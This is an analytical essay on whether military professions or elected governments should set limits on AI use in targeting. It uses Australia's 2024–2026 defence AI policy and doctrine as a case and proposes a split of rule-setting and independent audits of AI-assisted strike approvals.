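Military discipline is stronger than that of most professions. A court martial can imprison an officer, while a medical board can only stop a doctor from practising. But Afghanistan shows that severe penalties deter little when nobody outside the unit can find out what happened.

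### What Australia's experience shows

Australia offers a rough test of what happens while a military profession waits to write its own limits. Jones finished his article after 13 October 2025, the date of an article he cites. The journal issue must have been ready before the government released the 2026 National Defence Strategy in April, because the foreword describes the strategy as forthcoming.

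| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Stuart calls self-regulation perhaps the Army's most pressing concern |
| Between October 2025 and April 2026 | Jones calls for limits on AI in doctrine, policy and practice |
| March 2026 | The Australian Department of Defence issues its AI policy, which lists no human-only decisions |
| May 2026 | Stuart reports on his two-year review of the profession and announces no rule on AI |
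| July 2026 | The Cove finds no standard in published doctrine for a commander who receives an AI recommendation |

At first sight, this seems to support Jones, especially because the ideas had been available for years. The Cove lists Australian research on ethical limits for autonomous weapons from 2018, and the department's own scientists published a method for ethical AI in 2020.

However, the missing document was doctrine, which officers write. The March policy had left that work to the profession, and no minister appears to have stopped them. The gap in July therefore reflects a profession that hadn't yet led as much as a slow government.

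Four months is also a short time to judge anyone on. On the American timetable of 300 days, a team that started when the policy appeared would have been at most about halfway through a revision by the end of July. The Cove reports that the doctrine review was under way.

The Army couldn't have closed the gap alone either. The Cove says a standard would naturally belong in the ADF's publications on targeting and on the law of armed conflict, which apply to all three services. Stuart made clear in 2024 that he spoke only for the Army. He could have given orders to his own soldiers, but orders to a joint headquarters would have needed the agreement of the navy and air force.

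There is also no obvious army that wrote its own limits first to compare with Australia. American military writers often begin with the ministry's wording. Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, a paper for an ethics symposium at the US Army's staff college, takes its standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09. He argues that traditional military ethics can give the phrase content, but he doesn't turn it into a rule for a strike. The paper is an example of officers' education following policy, though a single paper can't establish how the whole American profession thinks.

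The Cove's five draft procedures come closest to the profession writing its own limits first. Their author wrote them within about four months of the policy, without waiting for the official doctrine. They bind nobody unless a commander adopts them.

### Leading and waiting compared

| Criterion | The profession writes first | The profession waits for government |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A unit can adopt a procedure in days; joint doctrine takes months | Often years, though a determined government can act within weeks |
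| Expertise | Strong on operations, weaker on software and public values | Can draw on scientists, lawyers and the public, but is further from the strike |
| Legitimacy | Indirect, through the government's authority over the forces | Direct, if elected politicians make the decision |
| Binding force | Strong for orders, weak for doctrine | Strong for law and for specific policy, weak for principles |
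| Durability | A new commander or chief can change it | A new minister can change policy; law lasts longer |
| Openness | Often restricted | Laws are public; policies may be secret or vague |

Speed is the profession's clearest advantage, but officers also have to practise a rule once it is written. An officer quoted by The Cove complained that Australia's doctrine cycle is slower than the enemy's and that its training cycle is slower still. Stuart believes that armies in current wars adapt within days or weeks. A procedure that a brigade adopts quickly will do little good if its officers don't practise it until six months later.

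The profession's expertise is also narrower than Jones suggests. Officers know how a targeting cell works under pressure, but few could judge whether a software company had tested its model properly. They have no special authority on how much risk Australians should accept to spare foreign civilians. Public servants and politicians may not know either, but voters can hold them accountable for the choice at an election.

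A ban tends to last longer if it is written into law, and a working method if the military profession writes it. The Joint Chiefs' method for estimating civilian harm remained in use under presidents of both parties, probably because it helped commanders plan strikes and gave politicians little reason to remove it. The public can't rely on the military or politicians for openness, since the American targeting doctrine is unpublished and the update of Directive 3000.09 is overdue.

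### Dividing the work

Neither officers nor ministers do well on every criterion, so the most promising arrangement gives each group the part it does best. The government would set a short list of decisions reserved for humans. Officers would write the standards for carrying out those decisions, and people outside the chain of command would check whether units followed the standards. Australian medicine works roughly this way, as did the rule that sent the most dangerous strikes of 2003 to Rumsfeld for a decision.

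An Australian government might decide that a human must approve each attack on people, and that only the defence minister may suspend this rule. Officers would then decide what evidence the approver needs, how recent it must be, and which rank can approve which kind of strike. If exercises showed that a two-minute limit on the age of an image was impractical for slow-moving targets, officers could raise it to five minutes without asking the minister, but they couldn't remove the requirement for human approval.

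Officers can still go first under this arrangement. The Chief of the Defence Force, who commands all three services, could immediately issue an interim order stricter than existing policy and send it to the minister to confirm, amend or reject. This keeps Jones's advantage in speed and leaves the final decision with an elected government. It would also guard against officers writing looser rules. They could, on their own authority, tighten the rules on which decisions are reserved for humans, but they would need the minister's signature to loosen them, and the minister would have to tell Parliament.

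Australia already has bodies that could audit AI-assisted strikes. The Australian Department of Defence lists parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security among the bodies that oversee it. The last of these opened a preliminary inquiry into the intelligence agencies' use of AI in 2024. But the policy doesn't assign any of them this task, and its list leaves out the Inspector-General of the ADF, whose office ran the Afghanistan inquiry. That office would be a natural choice because it understands military operations and doesn't answer to the commanders it investigates.

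An auditor could review a random sample of strike approvals instead of every one. If 10% of approvals broke the rule, a sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one breach. If only 1% did, the chance would fall to about 26%, so finding rare breaches would require larger samples or reports from people inside the cell. The auditor would also have to compare the records with independent evidence, such as the original images, because the soldiers in Afghanistan had produced plausible paperwork.

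This arrangement could fail if the government wrote its part badly. A minister who required only "appropriate" human involvement would leave officers to decide a question that belongs to elected politicians and give auditors no clear rule to check against. Officers should then ask for a specific answer in writing and keep their interim order in force until they get one. The arrangement could also fail if a government refused to let auditors see classified records or a partner refused access to its software. Given Stuart's fair complaint about ten external bodies, it would be better to give an existing inspector the security clearances, technical staff and legal power to examine these strikes than to create an eleventh body.
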